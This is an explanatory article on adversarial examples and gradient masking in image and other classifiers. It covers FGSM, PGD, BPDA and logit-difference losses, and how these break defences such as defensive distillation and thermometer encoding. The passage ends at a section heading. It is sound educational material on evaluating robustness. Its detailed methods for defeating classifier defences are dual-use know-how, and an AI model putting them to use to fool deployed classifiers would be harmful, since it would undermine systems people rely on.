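# Security through obscurity in adversarial defences: how gradient masking, unreadable code and hidden models create false robustness

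## Attacks, defences and the role of secrecy

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model classifies it wrongly. Audio, text and malware classifiers are vulnerable too, though most research uses images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have proposed many defences since then, and most failed soon after publication. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing such defences, attributes much of this failure to the difficulty of the tests. A designer who attacks her own model and finds no adversarial examples may have built a robust model, or she may have built one that makes the usual attacks malfunction but is as easy to fool as it was without the defence. This protection lasts until an attacker works out why the attacks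 malfunction. Security engineers call it security through obscurity, which means relying on an attacker's ignorance of how a system works.

The term "adversarial example" has no single agreed meaning. Goodfellow (2018), who coined it, prefers a wide definition: any input an attacker designs to make a model err. Most papers on defences use the narrower sense of a small change to a natural input, because researchers can define a limit on the change exactly.

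### How attacks use the gradient

The best-known adversarial example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and added noise too faint to see. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of the images reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. The noise changed each pixel value by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's scale, the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

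That 0.007 is the perturbation budget, the largest alteration the attacker may make. Write $x$ for the original image as a list of pixel values, $x'$ for the altered image and $\varepsilon$ for the budget. The usual rule is

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

which means that no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Papers that use CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes, often set $\varepsilon$ at 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-step scale of a digital image. Real attackers face no such rule. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit matches real threats poorly, and defend it on the ground that a model which fails within so tight a budget will almost certainly fail under looser ones.

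The attacker also needs a measure of how close the model is to a mistake. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ serves for this. It is a number that is small when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a high probability, and large when it does not. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the loss. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to raise it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises, and one backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

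$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why changes nobody can see have such a large effect. The model's score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ pixel values. If the attacker shifts each value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget per value, $\varepsilon$, stays fixed while $n$ grows with the image. With invented but plausible numbers, 150,000 pixel values, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 0.007 give a shift of 10.5, easily enough to overturn a classification. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects on the score cancel on average. The attacker's advantage therefore lies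 almost entirely in knowing the direction, which comes from the gradient.

FGSM finds the worst alteration only if the loss rises in a straight line across the whole budget. Where the loss curves, an attacker does better to take many small steps and compute the gradient afresh at each one. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

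Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD for defence in adversarial training, where the designer attacks the model at every training step and trains it on the altered images.

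### Why a measured score is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted alteration. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$,

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single wrong answer anywhere within the budget brings an image's contribution to zero.

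Nobody can compute this minimum by trying everything. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at a budget of 8/255 each may take up to 17 levels, so the number of permitted alterations has nearly 3,800 digits. Researchers run an attack $A$ instead, which proposes one altered image $A(x_i)$ for each original, and report

$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A(x_i)) = y_i\big].$$

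The minimum is taken over a set that includes the proposed image, so it cannot exceed the result on that image. Averaging over the test set gives $R \le R_A$ for every attack that keeps to the budget, with equality only if the attack succeeds on every image that has an adversarial example. Some methods prove a lower bound on $R$, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that these methods mostly worked on networks designed for them, and certified far less robustness than the best unproven defences appeared to have.

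The figures that Mądry and colleagues reported for a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255 show how loose the upper bound can be.

| Attack on the same network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on a copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, built on an independently trained copy of the defended network | 64.2% |
| FGSM, built on the network itself | 56.1% |
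| PGD, 7 steps, built on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, built on the network itself | 45.8% |

Every row tests the same network. Someone who had run only the attack in the second row could have reported that the defence stopped the attacker almost completely, and the figure would have been accurate for that attack. The table establishes that the network's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%.

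Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. They define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack achieves. In terms of accuracy this becomes

$$R_A = R + \underbrace{(R_A - R)}_{\text{obscurity to } A}.$$

A designer can thus raise the reported score by making the model more robust, which raises $R$, or by making the attack weaker, which raises only the second term. The score alone does not reveal which has happened. Uesato and colleagues re-tested five defences with stronger attacks. Four lost between 15 and 75 percentage points and ended at about 10% or less. The fifth was adversarial training with PGD, and there they found hardly any obscurity. Their gradient-free attack, SPSA, left that model with 51% accuracy against 47%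 for PGD, and succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. (They call this evidence "far from conclusive", and rightly, since a third attack might have found more.)

Raising the second term takes very little skill. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest between attackers and defenders, with a warm-up round in which the attacks were fixed in advance. To show how little a win in the warm-up would mean, the paper included a defence, a few lines of code long, that completely stopped both of the round's small-perturbation attacks without improving the underlying classifier. The defence adds random noise to the image, then replaces the model's output probabilities with a 1 for the top class and a 0 for every other. One attack moves along the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's label changes, and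 the noise shifts that surface slightly between queries. The other attack estimates the gradient from small changes in the output probabilities, which disappear when the output is only ones and zeros.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is any effect that makes a model's gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes it as "breaking the optimizer without actually moving the class decision boundaries substantially". The gradient may be missing, be zero nearly everywhere, or point away from the boundary. In each case PGD fails to find an adversarial example, so the image wrongly appears safe.

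The definition covers both deliberate and accidental masking. Some designers mask gradients on purpose, for instance by replacing smooth units in the network with hard thresholds. Kurakin and colleagues observe that many forms of adversarial training also seem to mask gradients without being designed to. Masking that follows from a defence's design is usually called obfuscated gradients, a term from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). That paper distinguished three types and circumvented seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year.

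### What the attacker knows

Any claim of robustness assumes something about what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and code, and can compute any gradient that exists. With black-box access, the attacker knows none of these, and much then depends on whether they can query the model.

An attacker who can send inputs and see outputs can estimate the gradient without ever computing it. SPSA, for example, picks a random pattern $v$ of plus and minus ones, adds a small multiple $\delta$ of it to the image, subtracts the same multiple, and compares the two results:

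$$g = \frac{F(x + \delta v) - F(x - \delta v)}{2\delta}\, v,$$

where $F$ is a score computed from the model's outputs. The average of many such estimates approximates the slope. The cost is in queries, and according to Carlini and colleagues more than 100,000 for an attack is not abnormal. If the model returns only a label, with no probabilities, the attacker can still follow the decision boundary by trial and error, at a higher price. Queries also allow the attacker to train a substitute, a private copy that imitates the target's answers, and to attack that with PGD.

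An attacker who cannot query the target model is limited to transfer attacks. She builds adversarial examples on a model of her own and hopes that they also fool the target. They often do, because models with different architectures and training data tend to share mistakes. But Kurakin and colleagues give success rates ranging from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Attackers improve their odds by building examples that fool several models at once.

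A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that is robust to white-box attacks is also robust to black-box attacks, but the reverse does not hold. Gradient masking protects badly because it hardly moves the decision boundary, so the masked model still misclassifies adversarial examples built on an unmasked one. For this reason, *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, discusses gradient masking under the heading of security by obscurity, and notes that attackers easily get round it with substitute models.

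### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case against relying on secrecy is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the system should need no secrecy and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key has to stay secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A cipher's design is hard to keep secret because many people use it, and an enemy can capture equipment, bribe staff or take the software apart. The owner of a leaked key can pick another, but everyone who depends on a leaked secret design needs a new one. Secrecy can still be useful as an extra layer, and governments do keep some sound ciphers secret, but a system's security shouldn't depend on it.

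Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, treating the defence as the cipher. A tester should assume that the attacker knows the defence completely, and they consider it unreasonable to rely on the algorithm staying secret even when the attacker has only black-box access. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easily replaceable, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak, and non-extractable, so that queries reveal nothing about it. Randomness that the model draws afresh for each input qualifies, provided that the attacker knows the distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can recover the vector by subtraction. Anyone who builds a secret key into a defence should explain why it meets both conditions.

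The weights themselves look like a poor candidate for the key, because replacing them means training again, and a newly trained model tends to share its predecessor's adversarial examples. In the figures from Mądry and colleagues above, examples built on an independently trained copy cut the defended network's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while the same attack with the real weights cut it to 50.0%. An attacker who knew the training recipe but not the weights therefore still caused about three-fifths of the accuracy loss caused by an attacker with the weights.

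The value of secrecy also depends on why robustness is wanted. Making mistakes hard to find has some value against a spammer who probes a filter. But researchers also use adversarial examples to find out how badly a model can fail on inputs that nobody chose maliciously. A fault that occurs once in a billion inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of turning up in a million random tests, whereas a directed search may find it at once. If a defence only disables the search, the fault remains. Brown and colleagues required open defences in their contest for this reason. They wanted models that make no confident mistakes, rather than models whose mistakes are hard to find.

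### Three kinds of obscurity

Obscurity enters the evaluation of defences in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

Misleading gradients can make PGD fail even when the attacker has all the model's weights and code and runs the attack correctly. A different attack may succeed, such as a gradient-free search, a transfer from an unmasked model, or one that substitutes a smooth approximation for the component that spoils the gradient.

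Incomprehensible code hinders the person designing an attack but does not affect the attack algorithm. To design an adaptive attack, one tailored to a particular defence, someone must understand what the defence computes. If the code is tangled, incomplete or wrong, understanding it may take more work than the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who examined the nine conference defences spent five times as long re-implementing them as evaluating their security.

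Withholding a model is secrecy in the ordinary sense. The attacker can at most query it, and the score depends heavily on how well she guesses what she is attacking, as the gap between 86.0% and 64.2% in the table suggests.

White-box access removes only the obscurity that comes from withholding the model and code. An attacker who has both may still face misleading gradients and unreadable code, so a designer can truthfully describe an evaluation as white-box and still report a robustness score that is mostly due to obscurity.

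## Gradients that are zero, wrong or numerically unstable

PGD works only if the computed gradient has roughly the right signs. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, distinguish three ways in which the design of a defence can spoil it:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. They occur when a defence contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or when the computer's arithmetic loses a derivative that exists on paper.
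- Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image, so a gradient computed under one set of choices may be of little use under the next.
- Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that put the image through a very long computation before classifying it. The derivative of a long chain of steps is a product of many factors, which can shrink towards zero or grow out of control.

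The attacker's remedy depends on the type of gradient masking. If the defence is random, she averages the gradient over many draws. If it uses a long computation, she looks for a shorter way to compute the same result. If the gradients are shattered, she uses more numerically stable arithmetic or a substitute derivative.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2016. It alters the softmax function, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw scores $z_i$, or logits, into probabilities. With a temperature $T$ the function is

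$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Ordinary networks use $T = 1$. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a temperature near zero gives almost all the probability to the class with the largest logit.

The designer first trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100. She runs it on the training images and records its probabilities as new "soft" labels, which may show, for instance, that a handwritten 7 looks a little like a 1. She then trains a second network of the same shape on these labels at the same temperature, and uses it at temperature 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the hope that soft labels might keep the second network from fitting the training images too closely, and so remove "blind spots" in which adversarial examples could lie.

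In the first tests of defensive distillation, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) also reported, in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, that FGSM succeeded less than 1.5% of the time at temperature 100 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The change of temperature accounts for these figures. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the second network can express confidence only by producing logits about 100 times larger than usual. When the network goes into use, nothing divides them. Take two classes, the true one $y$ and another $j$, and call $g = z_y - z_j$ the logit gap. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $L = -\log p_y$, and its gradient is

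$$\nabla_x L = p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y), \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}} \approx e^{-g}.$$

The factor $\nabla_x(z_j - z_y)$ gives the direction in which to change the image. The factor $p_j$ is a positive number that scales the whole gradient. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so in exact arithmetic the size of $p_j$ does not affect the attack.

However, a computer has to store $p_j$. Suppose the distilled network gives the true class a probability of 99.3% at temperature 100, which corresponds to a gap of 5 after the division. The gap before the division is 500, so at temperature 1 the factor becomes $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$. The smallest positive number in the usual 32-bit format is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores zero, every entry of the gradient becomes zero, and PGD stays where it started.

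The gradient goes wrong long before it reaches zero. Software computes it in two parts, $p_y - 1$ for the true class's logit and $p_j$ for the other's, which should be equal and opposite. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 lie about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. At a gap of 15 the rounding can already distort $p_y - 1$ by about a tenth. Above a gap of about 17, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 and its part of the gradient disappears. PGD then works to raise the wrong class's logit and makes no attempt to lower the true one's, which is a worse direction but may still succeed. Only above a gap of about 104 does $p_j$ round to zero as well. The limits depend on the number format:

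| Number format | $p_y$ becomes exactly 1 above a gap of about | $p_j$ becomes exactly 0 above a gap of about |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 8 | 17 |
| 32-bit | 17 | 104 |
| 64-bit | 37 | 745 |

In the example with a gap of 500, switching to 64-bit numbers would get PGD moving again, even though the network would be no weaker.

Attackers have simpler remedies. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by the temperature before the softmax. This turns the gap of 500 back into 5, and the factor $e^{-500}$ into $e^{-5}$, or 0.007, which any format can hold. With this correction and two other minor changes, a standard attack that limits how many pixels it alters made the network assign 96.4% of MNIST images to a class the attacker chose. The successful attacks altered 4.7% of the pixels on average.

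The other remedy leaves out the softmax altogether. The attacker replaces the cross-entropy with a difference of logits,

$$\ell(x') = \max_{j \ne y} z_j(x') - z_y(x'),$$

which is positive exactly when the model errs. Its gradient is $\nabla_x(z_j - z_y)$, without the exponential factor. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies this gradient by 100 and leaves its signs alone. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner built three attacks on the logits, one for each of three ways to measure the size of an alteration. All three succeeded on 100% of images, with distillation or without it. They also built high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and found that these fooled the distilled one, as one would expect if distillation had hardly moved the decision boundary.

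*Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) reports that much simpler methods also get past distillation, including a gradient-sign attack aimed at a chosen class. This is probably because an attacker who wants class $t$ lowers $-\log p_t$, and the gradient of that loss contains the factor $1 - p_t$. When the network is confident of another class, this factor is close to 1, so it doesn't round to zero. The cross-entropy gradient can therefore work for an attack that moves towards a particular wrong class, even though it fails for one that only moves away from the true class.

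The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that distillation can count as gradient masking, and reports that Papernot and colleagues later extended the method to deal with its numerical instabilities.

### Large logits without a defence

A network can produce such logits without distillation if its task is easy enough. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, studied classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. They trained six models of ordinary design without defences, including ResNet-20, a convolutional network. They trained one version of ResNet-20 only on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles. When they attacked that version with PGD, the first gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 test images. A support vector machine, the simplest of the six models, gave no zero gradients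 on the same kind of image.

They worked through two similar-looking images by hand. In one, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8, and the gradient was zero. In the other, the gap was 36.6 and the gradient was tiny but usable. The first gradient was zero even though its gap was below the limit of 104 in the table above. This is probably because the 32-bit format stores numbers below about $1.2 \times 10^{-38}$ less precisely, and many processors replace them with zero to save time. That would lower the limit to about 87. Mahmood and colleagues add that graphics processors often compute convolutions in an even less precise format by default, which can make zero gradients more common. Starting PGD from a random point does not reliably help, because the gradient can be zero there too.

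They then attacked the models with an improved version of PGD, once with the cross-entropy and once with a difference of logits (the top half of the scale-invariant loss in AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks). The results for ResNet-20 were as follows, with robust accuracy measured on clear bubbles in every row:

| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
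| Clear and doubtful marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and doubtful marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so true robust accuracy in the last column must be zero. The cross-entropy attack overestimated it by 64 points on one model and by 100 on the other. In the first row, measured accuracy rises with the budget, which is impossible for true robust accuracy because the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does.

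The last two rows also show that a zero gradient does not prove a model weak. At 8/255, the model trained on clear marks keeps 100% accuracy under both losses. The cross-entropy attack could not test that model, but the other attack had some power to do so and also found no adversarial examples.

Most image classifiers have smaller logit gaps, and floating-point error then costs the attacker less. In 2023 Yunrui Yu and Cheng-Zhong Xu proposed a loss that corrects for it. At every step the attacker measures the gap $\Delta$ between the two largest logits, multiplies all logits by $t/\Delta$ and computes the cross-entropy on the result. With their choice of $t = 1$, the top two logits are always exactly 1 apart. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derive the best value of $t$. The rounding error has a fixed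 upper limit, so its share of the result is smallest when the gradient itself is largest. With two classes, and while the model is still right, the gradient is proportional to

$$\frac{t}{1+e^{t}},$$

which peaks at $t \approx 1.28$. The value there is 0.278, against 0.269 at $t = 1$, so the original choice was already close to the best. With more classes the optimum depends on all the logits, and the attack recomputes it at each step.

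Their tests ran PGD for 100 steps at 8/255 on published CIFAR-10 defences. The "Neural level sets" model kept 79.1% accuracy with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.1% with either a logit difference or the rescaled loss. For most of the other models, the rescaled loss gave an accuracy only one to three points lower than the cross-entropy did, usually within half a point of the lowest accuracy reached by a much longer set of attacks.

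Yu and colleagues take this as proof that floating-point error is the core weakness of the cross-entropy, but their results do not establish that. When there are more than two classes, rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the gradient gives to each wrong class, and the experiments do not separate that effect from the reduction in rounding error. One model, trained by a method called MMA, kept 47.1% accuracy under the rescaled loss but only 39.8% under the longer set of attacks, so reducing rounding error did not expose the remaining false robustness of about seven points.

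### A real step forwards and a smooth one backwards

Higher precision is of no use when the exact derivative is zero. Rounding is the standard example, and some defences rely on it. Guo and colleagues, in a 2018 paper on input transformations, included one that reduces the number of levels each pixel may take. With three bits per value there are eight levels, and a pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes

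$$q(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(7x)}{7}.$$

$q(x)$ is a step function, so its derivative is zero on the flat stretches and does not exist at the jumps. The gradient of the classifier $f(q(x))$ contains this derivative as a factor, so it is also zero on the flat stretches. The attacker can still change the output. A pixel at 0.66 rounds to 5/7 (0.714), but if she lowers it by 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255, it rounds to 4/7 (0.571). The classifier then receives a change of 0.143, more than four times the budget.

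To attack such defences, Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the model and stores the output of every layer, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together, from the last layer to the first. BPDA uses a different function in each pass:

1. Run the complete defended model forwards, with the real rounding step, and compute the loss.
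2. Run the backward pass through the classifier in the ordinary way, as far as the rounded image $q(x)$.
3. At the rounding step, use the derivative of a smooth function that resembles it. Since $q(x) \approx x$, the function that returns its input unchanged will do. Its derivative is 1, so the gradient passes through as it is.
4. Take a PGD step on the original image $x$, and start again.

In symbols, the attacker uses

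$$\nabla_x f(q(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u = q(x)}.$$

Suppose the substitute gradient lowers the pixel at 0.66, and each step is 2/255. The first two steps bring it to 0.652 and 0.644, which still round to 5/7, so the classifier receives the same value for that pixel. The third brings it to 0.636, which rounds to 4/7. With the true derivative, PGD would never have taken the first step. The substitute gradients are slightly inaccurate, and the attack usually needs more steps than it would on an undefended model.

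The smooth function has to stay out of the forward pass. An attacker who used it in both passes would be attacking a model without the defence, and would not notice when the real step undid her changes. Athalye and colleagues tried this against two defences. The attack failed completely on one and was many times less effective than BPDA on the other.

Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, needs a different substitute because its output has another shape from its input. It turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones that shows which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. For the threshold $k/10$ the encoding is

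$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/10,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and BPDA replaces it in the backward pass with the ramp $\min(\max(x - k/10,\,0),\,1)$, which has a slope of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it.

Buckman and colleagues had tested the encoding with their own attack for discrete inputs, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). BPDA left 0% at that budget and 1% at half of it. When they combined the encoding with adversarial training, their attack left 80% and BPDA left 30%. Adversarial training alone keeps about 50%, so the encoding had made the model less robust, probably because the combined model was trained only against the weaker attack. There was already a sign of that attack's weakness in the published figures, where adversarial examples built on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, below the 80% left by the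 attack with full access.

BPDA depends on the attacker finding a good enough substitute, so its failure against a defence does not show that the defence is robust. It also doesn't help when the derivative exists but points the wrong way. Ma and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples with a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which is based on an image's distances to its nearest neighbours inside the network. These distances can be differentiated, but the gradient is calculated for the image's current neighbours, which change as the image moves. Ma and colleagues followed this gradient to attack the classifier and the LID measure together, and failed on every image. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and built high-confidence adversarial examples against the classifier alone. The detector classified 97% of them as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered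 images.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), including those on thermometer encoding, the input transformations and LID. These were all the accepted papers that argued for robustness under white-box access without a mathematical proof. They attacked each defence under its own paper's assumptions about the attacker, although LID's designers had offered it as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defence. The table compares the designers' own figures, where *Obfuscated Gradients* gives them, with the accuracy that remained under attack. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

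| Defence | Type of obfuscated gradient | Data | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy after the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | not given | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | not given | 0% |
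| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | None | CIFAR-10 | not given | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely circumvented and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly circumvented, because their attack on it succeeded for only 45% of images. Thermometer encoding belongs with the six even though it kept 30% accuracy when combined with adversarial training, because the encoding alone fell to 0% and adversarial training does better without it.

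The nine figures are not directly comparable because the budgets differ (cascade adversarial training faced 0.015, half of what most CIFAR-10 defences faced) and digits are much easier to defend than photographs. Cascade adversarial training survived with a low score partly because its designers had already tested it with a strong attack. At the same budget of 0.015, adversarial training with PGD keeps more than 70% accuracy.

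The sample is small, covering one year of one conference, and it excludes two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Still, all nine papers had passed peer review, and attackers broke seven of the defences using no more access than the designers had granted them. Both defences without obfuscated gradients train the model on adversarial examples.

### Quantised networks

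Manufacturers now routinely quantise networks, rounding their numbers to small integers, often of eight bits, so that the networks fit on a phone or a sensor. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, warn that this can create an illusion of robustness. The derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so gradients through a heavily quantised network vanish or become erratic, and simple gradient attacks fail. An attacker can get round this with a transfer attack from a full-precision copy, whose smooth gradients point in roughly the same direction. Huang and colleagues add that such attacks are often more successful against quantised models than against full-precision ones.

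The warning applies only to some forms of quantisation. If only the weights are integers, a layer still multiplies its input by fixed numbers, and those numbers are the derivative with respect to the input. The gradient is zero only if the network also rounds the values passed between layers and the software uses the exact derivative of the rounding.

Measurements on eight-bit networks that classify recordings of brain activity show no masking. *AERIAL* (2026) compares a small network called EEGNet in full precision with two quantised versions, one rounded after training and one trained with the rounding in place:

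| Version under attack | Attack built on that version | Attack built on the full-precision network |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded after training | 22.57% | 22.78% |
| Trained with rounding | 22.52% | 22.70% |

Attacks transferred from the full-precision network left the quantised network with very slightly higher accuracy than direct attacks did. If quantisation had masked the gradients, the transferred attacks should have left clearly lower accuracy. The result also does not support the idea that transfer attacks work especially well on quantised models, since the full-precision network itself kept 22.83% accuracy under direct attack.

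*AERIAL* reports a cosine similarity of 0.998 between the gradient of the version trained with rounding and the full-precision gradient, where 1 would mean the same direction. The exact derivative of a rounded network would be zero, so it could not agree this closely. The experiment used simulated quantisation, in which the software rounds each value but still calculates with ordinary numbers. Such software usually passes the gradient through the rounding step unchanged, as BPDA does, because training also needs a usable gradient. An attacker with the training software may therefore already have the substitute derivative, while one who differentiates the finished integer program gets zeros.

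A simulation might differ from the real device. When *AERIAL*'s quantised EEGNet ran on TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for deployed networks, its predictions matched the simulation on 97.84% of attacked inputs. The evidence covers eight-bit quantisation, where the levels lie close together. With two or three bits, quantised networks may behave less like full-precision ones.

### Spiking networks

Spiking neural networks have the same difficulty in a stronger form. Their neurons imitate nerve cells and send only pulses. In the common "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, a neuron keeps an internal voltage

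$$U_t = \beta\, U_{t-1} + X_t,$$

where $X_t$ is the input at time $t$ and $\beta$ sets how fast the old voltage leaks away. When $U_t$ passes a threshold, the neuron emits a pulse of 1 and resets, and otherwise it emits 0. The output is a step function of the voltage, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Without some substitute, nobody could train such a network by following gradients. Designers use a surrogate gradient, the derivative of a smooth curve that resembles the step, and keep the real pulses in the forward pass.

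Most early robustness tests reused the training surrogate for the attack. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give a false sense of security, because an attack's success depends heavily on the surrogate. It therefore runs each attack with several surrogates and counts an image as safe only if every version fails, which makes the attacks much more effective. BPDA also leaves the choice of substitute open, so a tester who tries only one smooth function on a quantising defence takes a similar risk.

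One case shows how hard it can be to tell a masked gradient from an unusual model. In *Fluently Lying*, Kang and Baek (2026) attacked four spiking object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a picture and label them. They used PGD to lower each detector's total confidence so that its boxes would disappear. This worked on three detectors. The fourth, EMS-YOLO, kept 71% of its boxes at a budget of 8/255, but nearly all of them became wrong. Its mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, fell from 0.528 to 0.042. A stronger attack, with 100 steps instead of 10, removed 89% of the boxes but left the score slightly higher, at 0.056.

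A stronger attack that does less damage is a common sign of gradient masking. Kang and Baek reject that explanation, partly because the attack removes steadily more boxes as the number of steps increases, and they are right on this point. The attack is designed to reduce confidence rather than precision, and the stronger version reduced confidence more.

Kang and Baek's results at different budgets are harder to reconcile with useful gradients. Ten steps of PGD removed 75% of EMS-YOLO's boxes at a budget of 2/255, 72% at 4/255 and only 29% at 8/255. The alterations that removed 75% were also allowed at the larger budgets, but PGD failed to find any as effective. Kang and Baek set the step size at a quarter of the budget, so steps that were too long for a surrogate gradient could explain this. The detector's accuracy still collapsed, so it could not be mistaken for a robust model. But its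 tendency to keep its boxes, which Kang and Baek present as a new kind of failure, may be partly due to an incomplete search by PGD.

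## Defences that use randomness or many repeated steps

Stochastic activation pruning, one of the nine conference defences, sets a random selection of neurons in every layer to zero each time it classifies an image. Random resizing and padding, another of the nine, scales a 299 × 299 pixel photograph to a random size of up to 330 × 330 and places it at a random position on a blank 331 × 331 canvas. An attacker who has read all the code still can't predict these random choices, so a gradient she computes only once may not help her.

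### Averaging over the random draws

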